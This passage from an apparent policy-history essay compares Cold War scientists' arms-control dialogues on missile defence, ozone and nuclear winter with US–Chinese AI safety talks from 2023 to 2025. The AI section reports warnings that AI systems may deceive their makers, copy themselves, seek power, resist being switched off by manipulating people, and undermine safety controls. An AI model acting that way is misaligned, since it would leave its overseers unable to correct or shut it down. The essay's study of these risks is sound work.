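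Opinions vary on how much the scientists contributed. Kubbig goes furthest, crediting the Americans in Pugwash and the study group with "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". Millionshchikov made a similar claim in September 1972, in a report on fifteen years of Pugwash for the Soviet Academy's governing body. According to Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, the ABM Treaty was one of six agreements that Millionshchikov traced to Pugwash proposals. But Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support for his group, and the six agreements cover most of the arms control of the period.

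Soviet scientists repeated the story in a letter to American colleagues in the 1980s. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, they recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was both counterproductive and futile, since fairly simple countermeasures could defeat it. They too had a reason to bring it up, as they were asking whether the Americans had changed their minds.

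All these accounts are weakest in showing that the scientists influenced the leaders. Soviet members of Pugwash had good connections, some of them through senior colleagues whom the leadership respected, but very little evidence survives of what they told Kosygin or Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader. Soviet leaders also heard the case against ABMs from American officials, and they had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms agreement with the United States, and they may have concluded that missile defence wouldn't work, in which case they would lose almost nothing by giving it up.

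According to the case study, it is about equally likely that Soviet leaders would have accepted limits for these reasons alone and that the scientists' warnings were crucial. In a reply to a reader, the author adds that Pugwash may have been necessary for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits itself, but was probably not necessary for the treaty. Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may also have influenced policy directly.

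The dates suggest that the argument played a modest role. If Millionshchikov accepted it in 1964, eight years passed before the treaty, and the premier, Kosygin, was still defending ABMs in 1967. Kosygin was evidently not held back by a failure to understand the argument. The scientists had probably helped to make it familiar in Moscow, so the leaders could draw on it when they had other reasons to want an agreement.

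Benjamin Wilson, a historian at Harvard, argues in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) that the American scientists were far less independent than they seemed. In his account, they represented powerful institutions, including successful weapons contractors, and often used the idea of stability, meaning that neither side is tempted to strike first, to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He says they consistently favoured more weapons research and dismissed disarmament, arguing that nobody could verify it and that the first country to rearm would gain a large advantage.

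Wilson criticises the scientists' motives, but an argument can be sound even if it suits the person who makes it. The table above holds regardless of who drew it up. His criticism does help to explain why the scientists proposed to limit one kind of weapon and leave the rest of the arsenals in place. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, so Kosygin's prediction that money saved on defence would go into missiles was reasonable.

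### Whether fear did any of the work

Soviet policy on missile defence changed between 1967 and 1972, but the picture of nuclear war hardly did. No event in those years resembled the fallout from the 1954 Bikini test, and Kosygin was already talking about forestalling a first nuclear war. Because the fear of nuclear war stayed roughly the same, it cannot by itself explain why Moscow moved from justifying anti-missile systems to restricting them. Changes in the military balance, in relations with Washington and in views of the technology are better explanations.

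Fear was still part of the argument. Country B adds missiles because it fears attack, and Country A hesitates to strike because it could not bear the retaliation. The argument depends on both fears. A ruler who expected to win a nuclear war, as Mao Zedong did in 1957, would have less reason to worry about keeping retaliation possible. Evangelista lists the Soviet memory of the Second World War and a "genuine fear of nuclear war" among the influences that favoured restraint, along with the cost of the arms race and the rough equality of the two arsenals. Fear brought people into the talks, and it probably also made Soviet leaders more willing to accept an agreement.

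Fear of nuclear war did not determine which policy people supported. Kosygin drew on it to defend missile shields and to call for the abolition of nuclear weapons. McNamara, who in June 1967 exclaimed "What an insane road we are both following", drew on it to argue that each side should leave itself open to destruction. Doty described mutual deterrence that year as an "unpleasant code by which to live" that had nevertheless worked.

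In the 1960s, the American and Soviet delegates to Pugwash took deterrence as the starting point for their discussions, while the Japanese scientists, whose country had experienced two atomic bombings, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Evangelista and colleagues discuss this dissent in connection with a study of Japanese Pugwash by Akira Kurosaki. The scientists most closely connected to the original image of catastrophe were the least attracted to the reasoning that led to the treaty.

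The missile defence case only partly supports the claim that dialogue produces a shared image of catastrophe. The meetings do seem to have changed what some Soviet scientists believed, and this is one of the better-documented examples of such a change. But these scientists already feared nuclear war, and the view they came to share was about how defences affect a rival's plans.

### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1990

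Ozone is a gas that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, mostly in the stratosphere, the layer of air above our weather. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were threatening it. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators because they were stable and harmless to handle. Their stability also lets them reach the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, and a further reaction frees the chlorine to repeat this, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

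The danger was a prediction, and nobody had measured any ozone loss that they could firmly blame on CFCs. But the human consequence was concrete, because more ultraviolet light would mean more skin cancer, a disease people knew and feared. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but industry resisted wider controls. Governments began negotiating under the UN Environment Programme in the early 1980s. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to restrict sprays too, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. They could not agree, so in March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but required no cuts. At the same meeting they asked the UN programme to keep working on a binding protocol, with 1987 as the target.

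Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. None of the models had predicted this. Satellite maps then showed the loss extending over all of Antarctica, and newspapers called it a hole, an image that anyone could grasp. In September 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century.

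The framework and the plan to negotiate cuts both came before the striking image of the ozone hole, and the cuts themselves came 28 months after it. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, denied in his later history of the negotiations that the hole led to the cuts. By his account, the delegates deliberately did not consider Antarctica because scientists could not yet explain what was happening there, and they based the protocol on models of gradual ozone loss around the world.

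He was right that the cause of the hole was unsettled. Besides chlorine, scientists were considering changes in the movement of polar air and the effects of the solar cycle. An American expedition in 1986 found chemical evidence that pointed to chlorine. The most convincing measurements came from aircraft that flew into the hole in August and September 1987, while diplomats were completing the protocol. These measurements showed that ozone fell where reactive chlorine rose. The scientists announced the results two weeks after the signing.

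The ozone hole may still have influenced the negotiations. Delegates could have had it in mind even though it was off the agenda, and voters could be alarmed by it before scientists had settled on an explanation. The political scientist Karen Litfin, who interviewed participants, argued that the discovery made them more willing to act before the evidence was complete. Benedick had some reason to prefer his account, in which diplomats acted on scientific foresight rather than in response to a scare. But Litfin's account is hard to test because other things changed in the same months. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The Reagan administration, usually hostile to regulation, also pressed for a strong protocol.

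The ozone hole's influence is easier to see after 1987, once scientists had tied it to CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel also reported ozone losses over the populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and within weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making the gases. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs entirely by 2000. They had agreed only to halve consumption in 1987, when the hole was already alarming but its cause was not yet known. This sequence is reasonable evidence that a vivid image helps, though the explanation and the northern losses may have mattered more.

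The ozone negotiations are only partly comparable to the Cold War. They were held between governments, so they cannot show what scientists from rival states need before they will meet. More importantly, ozone loss was not a contest between military rivals. No country kept CFCs to threaten another, and giving them up cost a government some money but did not weaken its defences. If one country cheated, everyone would be exposed to slightly more ultraviolet light, but no one would face a greater risk of surprise attack. Even the Soviet Union's main difficulty at Montreal concerned economic planning. It was building CFC factories under its five-year plan, and the other governments accepted a clause that let it finish them.

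## Nuclear winter, 1982 to 1990: a picture modelled rather than witnessed

Nobody has seen a nuclear winter. Scientists inferred it from calculations about smoke, some of which they could test fully only by burning a city. That makes nuclear winter the closest Cold War parallel to an AI catastrophe. By the end of 1983, American and Soviet scientists were describing it in much the same terms, over a television link between Washington and Moscow and in front of US senators. By then, some of their colleagues had been meeting to discuss arms control for more than two years.

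### From burning cities to failed harvests

Until 1982, people who studied the aftermath of nuclear war concentrated on blast, heat, radiation and damage to the ozone layer. That year the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out in the Swedish journal *Ambio* that earlier studies had left out smoke. They imagined a war of about 5,700 megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT) that struck most of the larger cities in the Northern Hemisphere and burned a million square kilometres of forest. They estimated that the smoke would block 50 to 99 per cent of the sunlight over much of the hemisphere for weeks.

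The CIA and other American intelligence agencies summarised the mechanism in *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment since declassified. Warheads exploding over cities start huge fires, whose black smoke absorbs sunlight. Rain washes smoke out of the lower air within weeks, but very hot fires can carry some of it up to the stratosphere, where there is no rain and it can stay much longer. The sun heats the smoke layer while the ground beneath it cools. Normally warm air rises from the ground and forms rain clouds, but a hot layer overhead suppresses this, so less rain falls to clear the smoke. Winds in the heated upper air may also spread the smoke to the Southern Hemisphere.

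Crops then fail for lack of warmth and light. A short frost in the growing season can ruin a harvest, and tropical plants suffer from even smaller changes. People could therefore starve in countries that no bomb had hit. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia is a mild precedent. It threw up about 200 million tons of fine particles and cooled the Earth by about 1°C on average. In 1816 summer frosts destroyed crops in Europe and the United States.

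The result depends on how much smoke there is, what it consists of, how high it rises and how long it stays. The share of sunlight that passes straight down through a cloud is e^−τ, where τ is the cloud's optical depth. According to the CIA, reasonable assumptions about the particles could put the optical depth anywhere from 0.02 to 3. At 0.02, 98 per cent of the light gets through, and at 3 only 5 per cent does. The total amount of smoke was uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

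### The American and Soviet models

The phrase "nuclear winter" comes from a study that Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published in *Science* in December 1983. The work grew out of research on Martian dust storms, which warm the planet's upper air and cool its surface. Their base case was a 5,000-megaton war with 10,400 warheads, in which about a fifth of the explosive power fell on cities and industry. In the model, this war produced 225 million tons of smoke and 960 million tons of fine dust. Sunlight in the northern middle latitudes fell by more than 95 per cent for over a week. The average surface temperature, normally 13°C, dropped to about −17°C within a month and stayed below freezing for about three months.

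The five scientists also modelled other wars. A 3,000-megaton attack on military targets that avoided cities had milder effects. An attack of only 100 megatons, with 1,000 small warheads on an area equal to about 100 cities, still had large effects, though they used different assumptions about the smoke in that case. Sagan suggested that there might be a rough threshold, somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, beyond which a nuclear winter would begin. If he was right, a country could destroy all its enemy's weapons in a surprise attack and still ruin itself. Threats of large-scale retaliation would also be harder to believe, because carrying them out would be suicidal.

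The model had only one dimension, altitude. A single column of air represented the whole planet, so the model left out the oceans, which store heat and would keep coasts milder.

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Center, presented a three-dimensional model in Sicily in August 1983, before the American study was public. Their grid was coarse, with cells of 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude and only two layers of air. A single run took 40 hours on their Soviet computer, and Aleksandrov estimated that an American Cray-1 could have done it in about eight minutes. Aleksandrov, a mathematician, told Leon Gouré, an American specialist on Soviet civil defence, that his team had some 20 mathematicians and computer scientists "and not a single meteorologist" (Goure 1985, *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*).

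| | American study | Aleksandrov and Stenchikov |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the war | 5,000 megatons (base case) | 10,000 megatons |
| Dimensions | Altitude only | Altitude, latitude and longitude |
| Oceans | Left out | Upper ocean that could cool |
| Intercepted sunlight that smoke absorbs | About half | All |
| Largest cooling | Up to 30°C | About 40°C over the United States |

The fourth row of the table contains a mistake. Smoke and dust absorb some sunlight and scatter some, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov treated the American figure for both effects combined as absorption alone. According to Goure (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, this exaggerated the absorption by a factor of three. The American scientist Michael MacCracken compared the error's effect to putting about a billion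 tons of smoke into the air, more than four times the American figure for smoke.

Stenchikov and an East German colleague, P. Carl, corrected the mistake in 1985 by reducing the optical depth from 7 to 2.2. By the formula above, an optical depth of 7 lets through less than 0.1 per cent of the light, while 2.2 lets through about 11 per cent. The corrected model produced a less severe winter.

### Smaller estimates, then larger ones

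Western scientists had already begun to revise their own figures. By late 1984, models that included the oceans showed cooling of around 10°C. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had worked on some of these models, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the climate after a nuclear war would look more like autumn than winter, and that the most apocalyptic conclusions were now extremely improbable. They still thought the cooling could do harm. An international project of some 300 scientists had just concluded that hunger could kill more people than the explosions. In 1990 the five scientists who wrote the original study reviewed the evidence and expected average summer cooling of 10 to 20°C over land in the northern middle latitudes.

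The idea lost more credibility in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan had warned that the smoke might disrupt the weather as far away as South Asia. The smoke stayed low, and only the region cooled.

Newer climate models made the danger look longer-lasting. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Stenchikov, who had by then moved to the United States, calculated that 150 million tons of soot would cool the Earth by an average of 7 to 8°C and leave it about 4°C colder even a decade later. Their model covered the upper atmosphere properly, so it could follow soot that the sun had heated and lifted beyond the reach of rain. In a companion study with other colleagues, they found that even 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities could lower the average global temperature by more than 1°C. In 2022 a group that included Robock estimated that a war between the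 United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people.

These results depend on an assumed quantity of soot high in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos simulated the fires themselves for the India–Pakistan case and found that most of the soot stayed low, with no lasting effect on the climate. Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had chosen a suburban area with too little to burn. Smoke from wildfires in western Canada in 2017 rose from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months as the sun warmed it, which confirmed that smoke can rise this way but not how much soot a burning city would produce.

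A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the subject in 2025 and still found large gaps in what scientists know about such fires. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a panel of 21 scientists to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The Secretary-General appointed the members in July 2025.

### Who was already talking in 1983

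The US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980. According to the American physicist von Hippel in *Arms Control Physics*, members of the committee began meeting a group from the Soviet Academy in June 1981, a year before Crutzen and Birks published their article. The talks therefore cannot have started because of nuclear winter. By early 1983 the two groups were discussing a ban on weapons that destroy satellites.

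On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a programme to develop a defence against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. More than 200 members of the Soviet Academy signed an appeal against it in April. In May, over 500 Soviet scientists met in Moscow and announced that they had formed the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. Its chairman was Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy. According to Goure, neither the April appeal nor the one the Moscow conference adopted mentioned the effect of nuclear war on the climate.

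Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had organised the committee to educate a new generation of Soviet scientists, himself included, about arms control, and to reopen the discussion of missile defence that had preceded the 1972 treaty. This time the roles would be reversed, and Soviet scientists would try to convince the Americans that such defences were a mistake. He did not mention nuclear winter.

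But the idea had reached Moscow by then. At the May conference the atmospheric physicist Georgy Golitsyn gave a paper on the climate after a nuclear war that used the forest fires Crutzen and Birks had imagined. In April a Soviet scientist had attended a private preview of the American study in Massachusetts. Goure says it was Aleksandrov, while the CIA names Golitsyn. So a few Soviet scientists had the new picture before the committee existed, but the available evidence suggests the committee was formed because of missile defence.

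Missile defence also led the committee to its first American partner. Only the Federation of American Scientists replied directly to the Soviet academicians' open letter on the subject, and Velikhov invited its leaders to visit. They accepted, although the federation had joined a partial boycott of Soviet science, mainly over the treatment of the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. Von Hippel, then the federation's chairman, travelled to the Soviet Union with the group in November 1983.

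The American study became public at a conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November. On the second day, a television link connected Sagan and other Americans with Velikhov and his colleagues in Moscow. (The CIA dates the link to 16 November, but that is the day *Pravda* reported it.) Sagan said that a wide range of studies in both countries supported the conclusions. The Soviet speakers agreed, with small variations. Yuri Izrael, head of the Soviet weather service, thought that gases from the fires might warm the Earth after the smoke cleared.

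Sagan then asked for data on the sizes of particles from Soviet bomb tests before 1963 and from large Soviet fires. He also asked which kinds of nuclear war his colleagues considered likely. After "a tense pause", Izrael answered that the discussions should continue and that he had questions too. The space scientist Roald Sagdeev proposed close cooperation and thought the test data could perhaps be used. Velikhov did not respond to the request in his closing remarks, and by mid-1985 the Soviet side had still sent nothing.

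On 8 December Velikhov, Aleksandrov and the physicist Sergei Kapitsa appeared with Sagan and other Americans at a forum in Washington sponsored by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield. Even the Soviet delegates gave different thresholds for a nuclear winter. Velikhov said one could follow a war of 100 megatons, while Kapitsa put the threshold at 500 to 1,000.

### What American intelligence concluded

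A year later, the CIA and two other agencies judged that Soviet work on nuclear winter came "almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models". Aleksandrov had visited the United States in 1978, 1980 and 1982 under a 1972 agreement on climate research. He had used a Cray computer at the National Center for Atmospheric Research and taken home two versions of an American climate model. The version he and Stenchikov used for nuclear winter was already obsolete in the United States. They took their assumptions about fires and smoke from Crutzen and Birks and from Sagan's group.

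The agencies also reported that Soviet scientists privately admitted large remaining uncertainties and errors in their work that made the results more severe. They expressed no such doubts in public. Aleksandrov told Soviet news agency readers in April 1984 that a nuclear war of any size would either end the human race or reduce it to a level "lower than prehistoric". The assessment describes Western scientists as amazed by this "intellectual dishonesty".

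It explains this as propaganda. The agencies believed that Moscow was using foreign scientists to persuade Western publics, and through them Western governments, to reduce their arsenals. Gouré reached the same conclusion from published sources, in work for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. At the May 1983 conference, the senior party official Boris Ponomarev had told scientists that their duty was to disclose "all the truth about the consequences of a nuclear war" and to show who was responsible for the danger.

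The Soviet state thought the picture was useful abroad but evidently considered it risky at home, and Soviet readers got a more cautious version. In an English-language supplement, the physicist Lev Feoktistov said that American bombs could burn down every forest in the Soviet Union and that the ash would hide the sun from everyone on Earth. The Academy's Russian text referred instead to bombs that could burn 10 million square kilometres of forest. In July 1984, official guidance warned civil defence instructors not to frighten people so much that they lost the will to resist.

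The agencies and Gouré's sponsor belonged to the government that the campaign was meant to influence, so they had reason to look for bad faith. Their technical criticism is more reliable, because scientists with the opposite interest agreed with it. Turco, the first author of the American study, would have gained from a sound Soviet confirmation, but he called the model "a very weak piece of work, crude and seriously flawed". Von Hippel, who worked closely with Velikhov and admired him, wrote that the Soviet studies had done more to spread concern among scientists in other countries than to explain nuclear winter.

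The CIA acknowledges in a footnote that a few Western scientists considered the work original and independent and thought it added to knowledge. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov were the first to simulate a nuclear winter in three dimensions, as Goure concedes, and the ocean in their model could change temperature, unlike those in the first American three-dimensional models. There is also an innocent explanation for the borrowed scenarios, which is that Soviet war plans and casualty estimates were secret, so a Soviet scientist who wanted to publish anything had to use Western ones.

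At the Senate forum Kapitsa went further, arguing that because nobody could test the theory by experiment, agreement between different groups was one of the few available checks. That is reasonable if the groups work from different evidence. But if two groups use the same estimate of smoke and it is ten times too high, they will agree and both be wrong. The Soviet results were some evidence that the cooling did not disappear when dimensions were added to the model, but they did not test the amount of smoke, which was the greatest uncertainty.

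It is harder to say whether the Soviet scientists believed what they said. Two of their compatriots, the climatologist Mikhail Budyko and the atmospheric physicist Kirill Kondratyev, criticised the work, so not everyone was following orders. Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid in March 1985, and nobody has established what happened to him. Stenchikov, at least, seems to have been sincere. He corrected the central mistake himself, although Soviet publications went on using the old results, and he was still studying nuclear winter in 2007, with Turco as one of his co-authors.

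Borrowing matters less for a shared image of catastrophe than for scientific confirmation, because two people can picture the same disaster even if one learned about it from the other. The intelligence findings raise the separate possibility that the two sides shared a description of the disaster without both believing it.

### Gorbachev's testimony

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In an interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that Salon published in 2000, he recalled that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life on Earth. He called this knowledge "a great stimulus to us" to act.

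Gorbachev could certainly have heard about nuclear winter. Velikhov, who knew him personally, said that he had himself briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff on it. But Gorbachev was speaking some fifteen years after the events, as an elder statesman who campaigned for disarmament and the environment. The CIA wrote in 1984 that it did not know what Soviet leaders privately thought, and predicted that the research alone would not change their weapons policy.

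A leader who believed in Sagan's threshold would have tried to get both arsenals below it. In the meantime he might have stored a year's food instead of a month's, and planned to avoid targeting cities that burn easily. The CIA listed larger food stocks as a possible early sign that nuclear winter had begun to influence Soviet thinking.

In January 1986 Gorbachev called for the abolition of all nuclear weapons by 2000, which would have taken both arsenals below Sagan's threshold. The treaties he signed did not go that far. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed a whole class of weapons but left each side with many thousands of warheads. The 1991 treaty on strategic arms allowed each side 6,000 by its counting rules, three times the top of Sagan's range. These treaties are imperfect evidence of what Gorbachev wanted, because an American president had to agree to them. But neither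 side seems to have used the threshold as a target.

Von Hippel wrote his account in 1989, while Gorbachev was in power, and he was keen to record what scientists had achieved. He traces several of Gorbachev's decisions to them:

- The Committee of Soviet Scientists helped persuade Gorbachev not to compete with Reagan's missile defence but to rely on cheaper countermeasures.
- Velikhov and American colleagues arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in 1986, which showed that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own territory.
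- West European researchers probably helped supply the reasoning behind the decision in 1988 to eliminate 10,000 Soviet tanks.

Von Hippel does not connect nuclear winter with any of these decisions. He thinks that an earlier halt to nuclear tests, between 1958 and 1961, inspired Gorbachev's halt in August 1985. This does not prove that nuclear winter had no influence, since an idea can make a leader more willing to act without determining what he does. But the specific advice in von Hippel's account concerned interceptors, seismometers and tanks.

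Gorbachev also had to deal with a real disaster, the explosion of the Chernobyl reactor in April 1986. Eighteen days later he extended the test moratorium in a televised speech about the accident. In an essay 20 years afterwards, he wrote that Chernobyl had opened his eyes "like nothing else" and had made it much easier to imagine a nuclear explosion. If both recollections are accurate, the accident made a deeper impression on him than the nuclear winter that scientists had described to him.

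Reagan spoke about nuclear winter at the time, in a February 1985 interview with the *New York Times*. He recalled a summer in the previous century that a volcano had ruined, and asked what a whole nuclear war would do. He remained committed to missile defence. The following month the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for it, since a defence might prevent the fires. Meanwhile, Velikhov's committee was citing the same catastrophe and opposing the programme. Nuclear winter probably added to a fear of nuclear war that both leaders already had, but it did not determine their positions on missile defence, the issue that divided them most.

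### What the picture added to the meetings

Nuclear winter gave scientists already in contact something new to work on. It brought Velikhov, Kapitsa and Aleksandrov to Washington in December 1983, and Velikhov used the trip to visit Princeton and the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet and Western researchers discussed it in Leningrad in May 1984. American and Soviet specialists held a technical meeting in Moscow that August and another in January 1985. An existing exchange on environmental science, which Izrael headed on the Soviet side, also took up the subject.

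The joint work was limited. According to the CIA, the Soviet side did not welcome proposals to run both countries' models with the same inputs, and higher authorities apparently vetoed joint experiments. The agencies suspected that Moscow feared a milder result. Turco and others went to Leningrad hoping for data on Siberian forest fires but got what he called "a rehash" of Aleksandrov's earlier paper.

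The seismic project of 1986 had no new image of catastrophe behind it. Velikhov raised the possibility of foreign monitoring with von Hippel in September 1985, and they organised a workshop in Moscow the following May. Less than two months later, American seismologists were collecting data 100 kilometres from the Soviet test site. The project did have a leader in Moscow who wanted to prove that he would accept inspection, and a scientist with access to him. Nuclear winter was the more frightening subject, but in 1984 the Soviet government was not ready to let foreigners see its data.

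Persuading the public was a larger part of the story, for Americans as well as for Moscow. Sagan described nuclear winter in *Parade*, an American Sunday newspaper supplement, the day before the Washington conference opened and almost two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. A foundation that campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised the Senate forum. By the autumn of 1984, Soviet broadcasts and press releases for foreign audiences were mentioning nuclear winter about once a week. Sagan seems to have fully believed what he said, while some of the Soviet speakers had private doubts. Both were trying to reach voters who would put pressure on Western governments.

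How the picture spread supports the claim that dialogue can produce a shared image. Aleksandrov could build his model quickly because he had spent months in American laboratories under an agreement made eleven years earlier for other reasons. Without those visits, Soviet scientists could still have read *Ambio*, and Golitsyn had his own work on Martian dust, but they would have had no three-dimensional model to present in the summer of 1983. The claim that dialogue needs a shared image first is weaker if that image is nuclear winter, since the academies' talks began without it. But the scientists in those talks could already picture Hiroshima and fallout, so their example cannot show that rivals would start talking with no shared image at all.

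## US–Chinese talks on AI, 2023 to 2025

Chinese and Western AI researchers held the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. Although AI had caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, they issued a joint statement that it might threaten humanity's existence. American and Chinese officials met for talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to people who were there, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical.

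### What the scientists wrote

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the meeting's statement in English and Chinese, with 19 signatories. The signatories wrote in English that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but in Chinese that it will pose one. The difference is small, since a risk is only a possibility either way, but it falls in the statement's most important sentence.

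The harms they named changed from one meeting to the next:

| Dialogue | Harms | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Misinformation, help for terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction, systems that escape human control, weakened institutions | Misuse now or soon, existential risk in the coming decades |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help design weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive their makers | Within our lifetimes |
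| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control or malicious use, with catastrophe for all humanity | At any time |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Systems that deceive people and escape their control | Early signs already visible |
| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Within a year for cyberattacks |

The Beijing list in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out "red lines", things that no AI system should do or be able to do. A tester could check whether a system copies itself without human approval, but checking whether it had "unduly" increased its power would be harder, since people would first have to agree on how much power is too much.

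The signatories did not describe what would happen after a system crossed one of these lines. Bertrand Russell's 1955 manifesto named three cities and described radioactive dust falling on fishermen, and the scientists at Pugwash estimated deaths in the hundreds of millions. Nothing in the Beijing list is as easy to picture. After the Venice meeting, Futurism complained that the scientists had said a lot about remedies but little about what the risks were or how they would arise. The complaint applies to the earlier statements too. The scientists asked for registration of powerful models, independent audits and a third of AI research budgets for safety, but they mostly did not describe the catastrophe these measures were meant to prevent.

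This vagueness may matter less than it seems. The scientists' case against missile defence rested on how one side's defences would affect the other side's plans, and it did not need a new picture of nuclear war. Similarly, governments could agree on a red line against AI systems copying themselves because they consider it a dangerous step, even if they disagree about where it would lead.

The most familiar disaster in the Beijing statement is nuclear war. The signatories wrote that during the Cold War "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", and that humanity had to coordinate again. They had not mentioned the Cold War at Ditchley. They may have had it in mind in Venice when they wrote, in a passage Gardels reprints, that trusted verification methods had allowed states to reach agreements despite political tensions. The comparison shows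 how large the scientists think the danger is, but not what an AI catastrophe would look like. The signatories are also generous to Cold War scientists, whose influence on governments is hard to establish.

By the Shanghai meeting, the scientists could point to evidence. They wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose head signed the statement, points out in its *Special Edition* (2025) that earlier statements had put such risks largely in the future. The day after the meeting ended, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner who also signed, told the World AI Conference in the same city that AI agents would want to survive and gain more control. He said people could not simply turn them off because the agents could manipulate them (Yicai Global, *'AI Godfather'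 Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). This is closer to an image of catastrophe, since a listener can imagine an AI agent talking an engineer out of switching it off. But the evidence concerned what AI systems had shown they might do, and nobody could point to a catastrophe they had caused.

In London the scientists turned to dangers easier to imagine. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the scientists expected that within a year people with minimal technical capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They presented this as a warning about biological misuse and, in the longer term, loss of control.

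### Geneva, May 2024

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and authorised the talks that began in Geneva the following May. In 2026 the Los Angeles Times, citing four people who attended, reported that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation reportedly dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. This is one newspaper's account, published two years later, and the attendees' names and how many of them were Chinese are not given.

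Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the newspaper two explanations. He said that Beijing sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". He also said that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any intellectual task a person can, was coming and would change everything, so talk of losing control of such a system struck them as "a bit abstract". A convincing demonstration of the danger might change the minds of officials who cannot imagine it, but officials who suspect a trap might regard the demonstration as part of it.

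In 1963 Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's bomb project, voiced a similar suspicion when he called the nuclear test ban a "big scam" by countries that had already done their testing. A Chinese official in 2024 could see American warnings about advanced AI in the same way, since the United States led in the technology and was withholding the chips China needed to catch up.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. He was warning the Trump administration against conceding too much in future talks, so he had a reason to emphasise Chinese bad faith.

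Chinese institutions had already described the danger. By April 2024, a month before the Geneva talks, a national standards committee had told AI providers to be cautious about models able to deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the passage. MIRI, an institute that campaigns on AI risk, collected encouraging statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including an official call to ensure that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments".

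People can acknowledge a danger without expecting it soon. In DigiChina's *Forum*, published in 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that while Chinese models lagged behind, decision makers in Beijing saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low-priority concern and thought it was enough to regulate how companies used them. If she is right, the Chinese delegation in Geneva may have meant what it said about runaway AI but considered its complaint about chips more urgent.

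### An agreement about nuclear weapons

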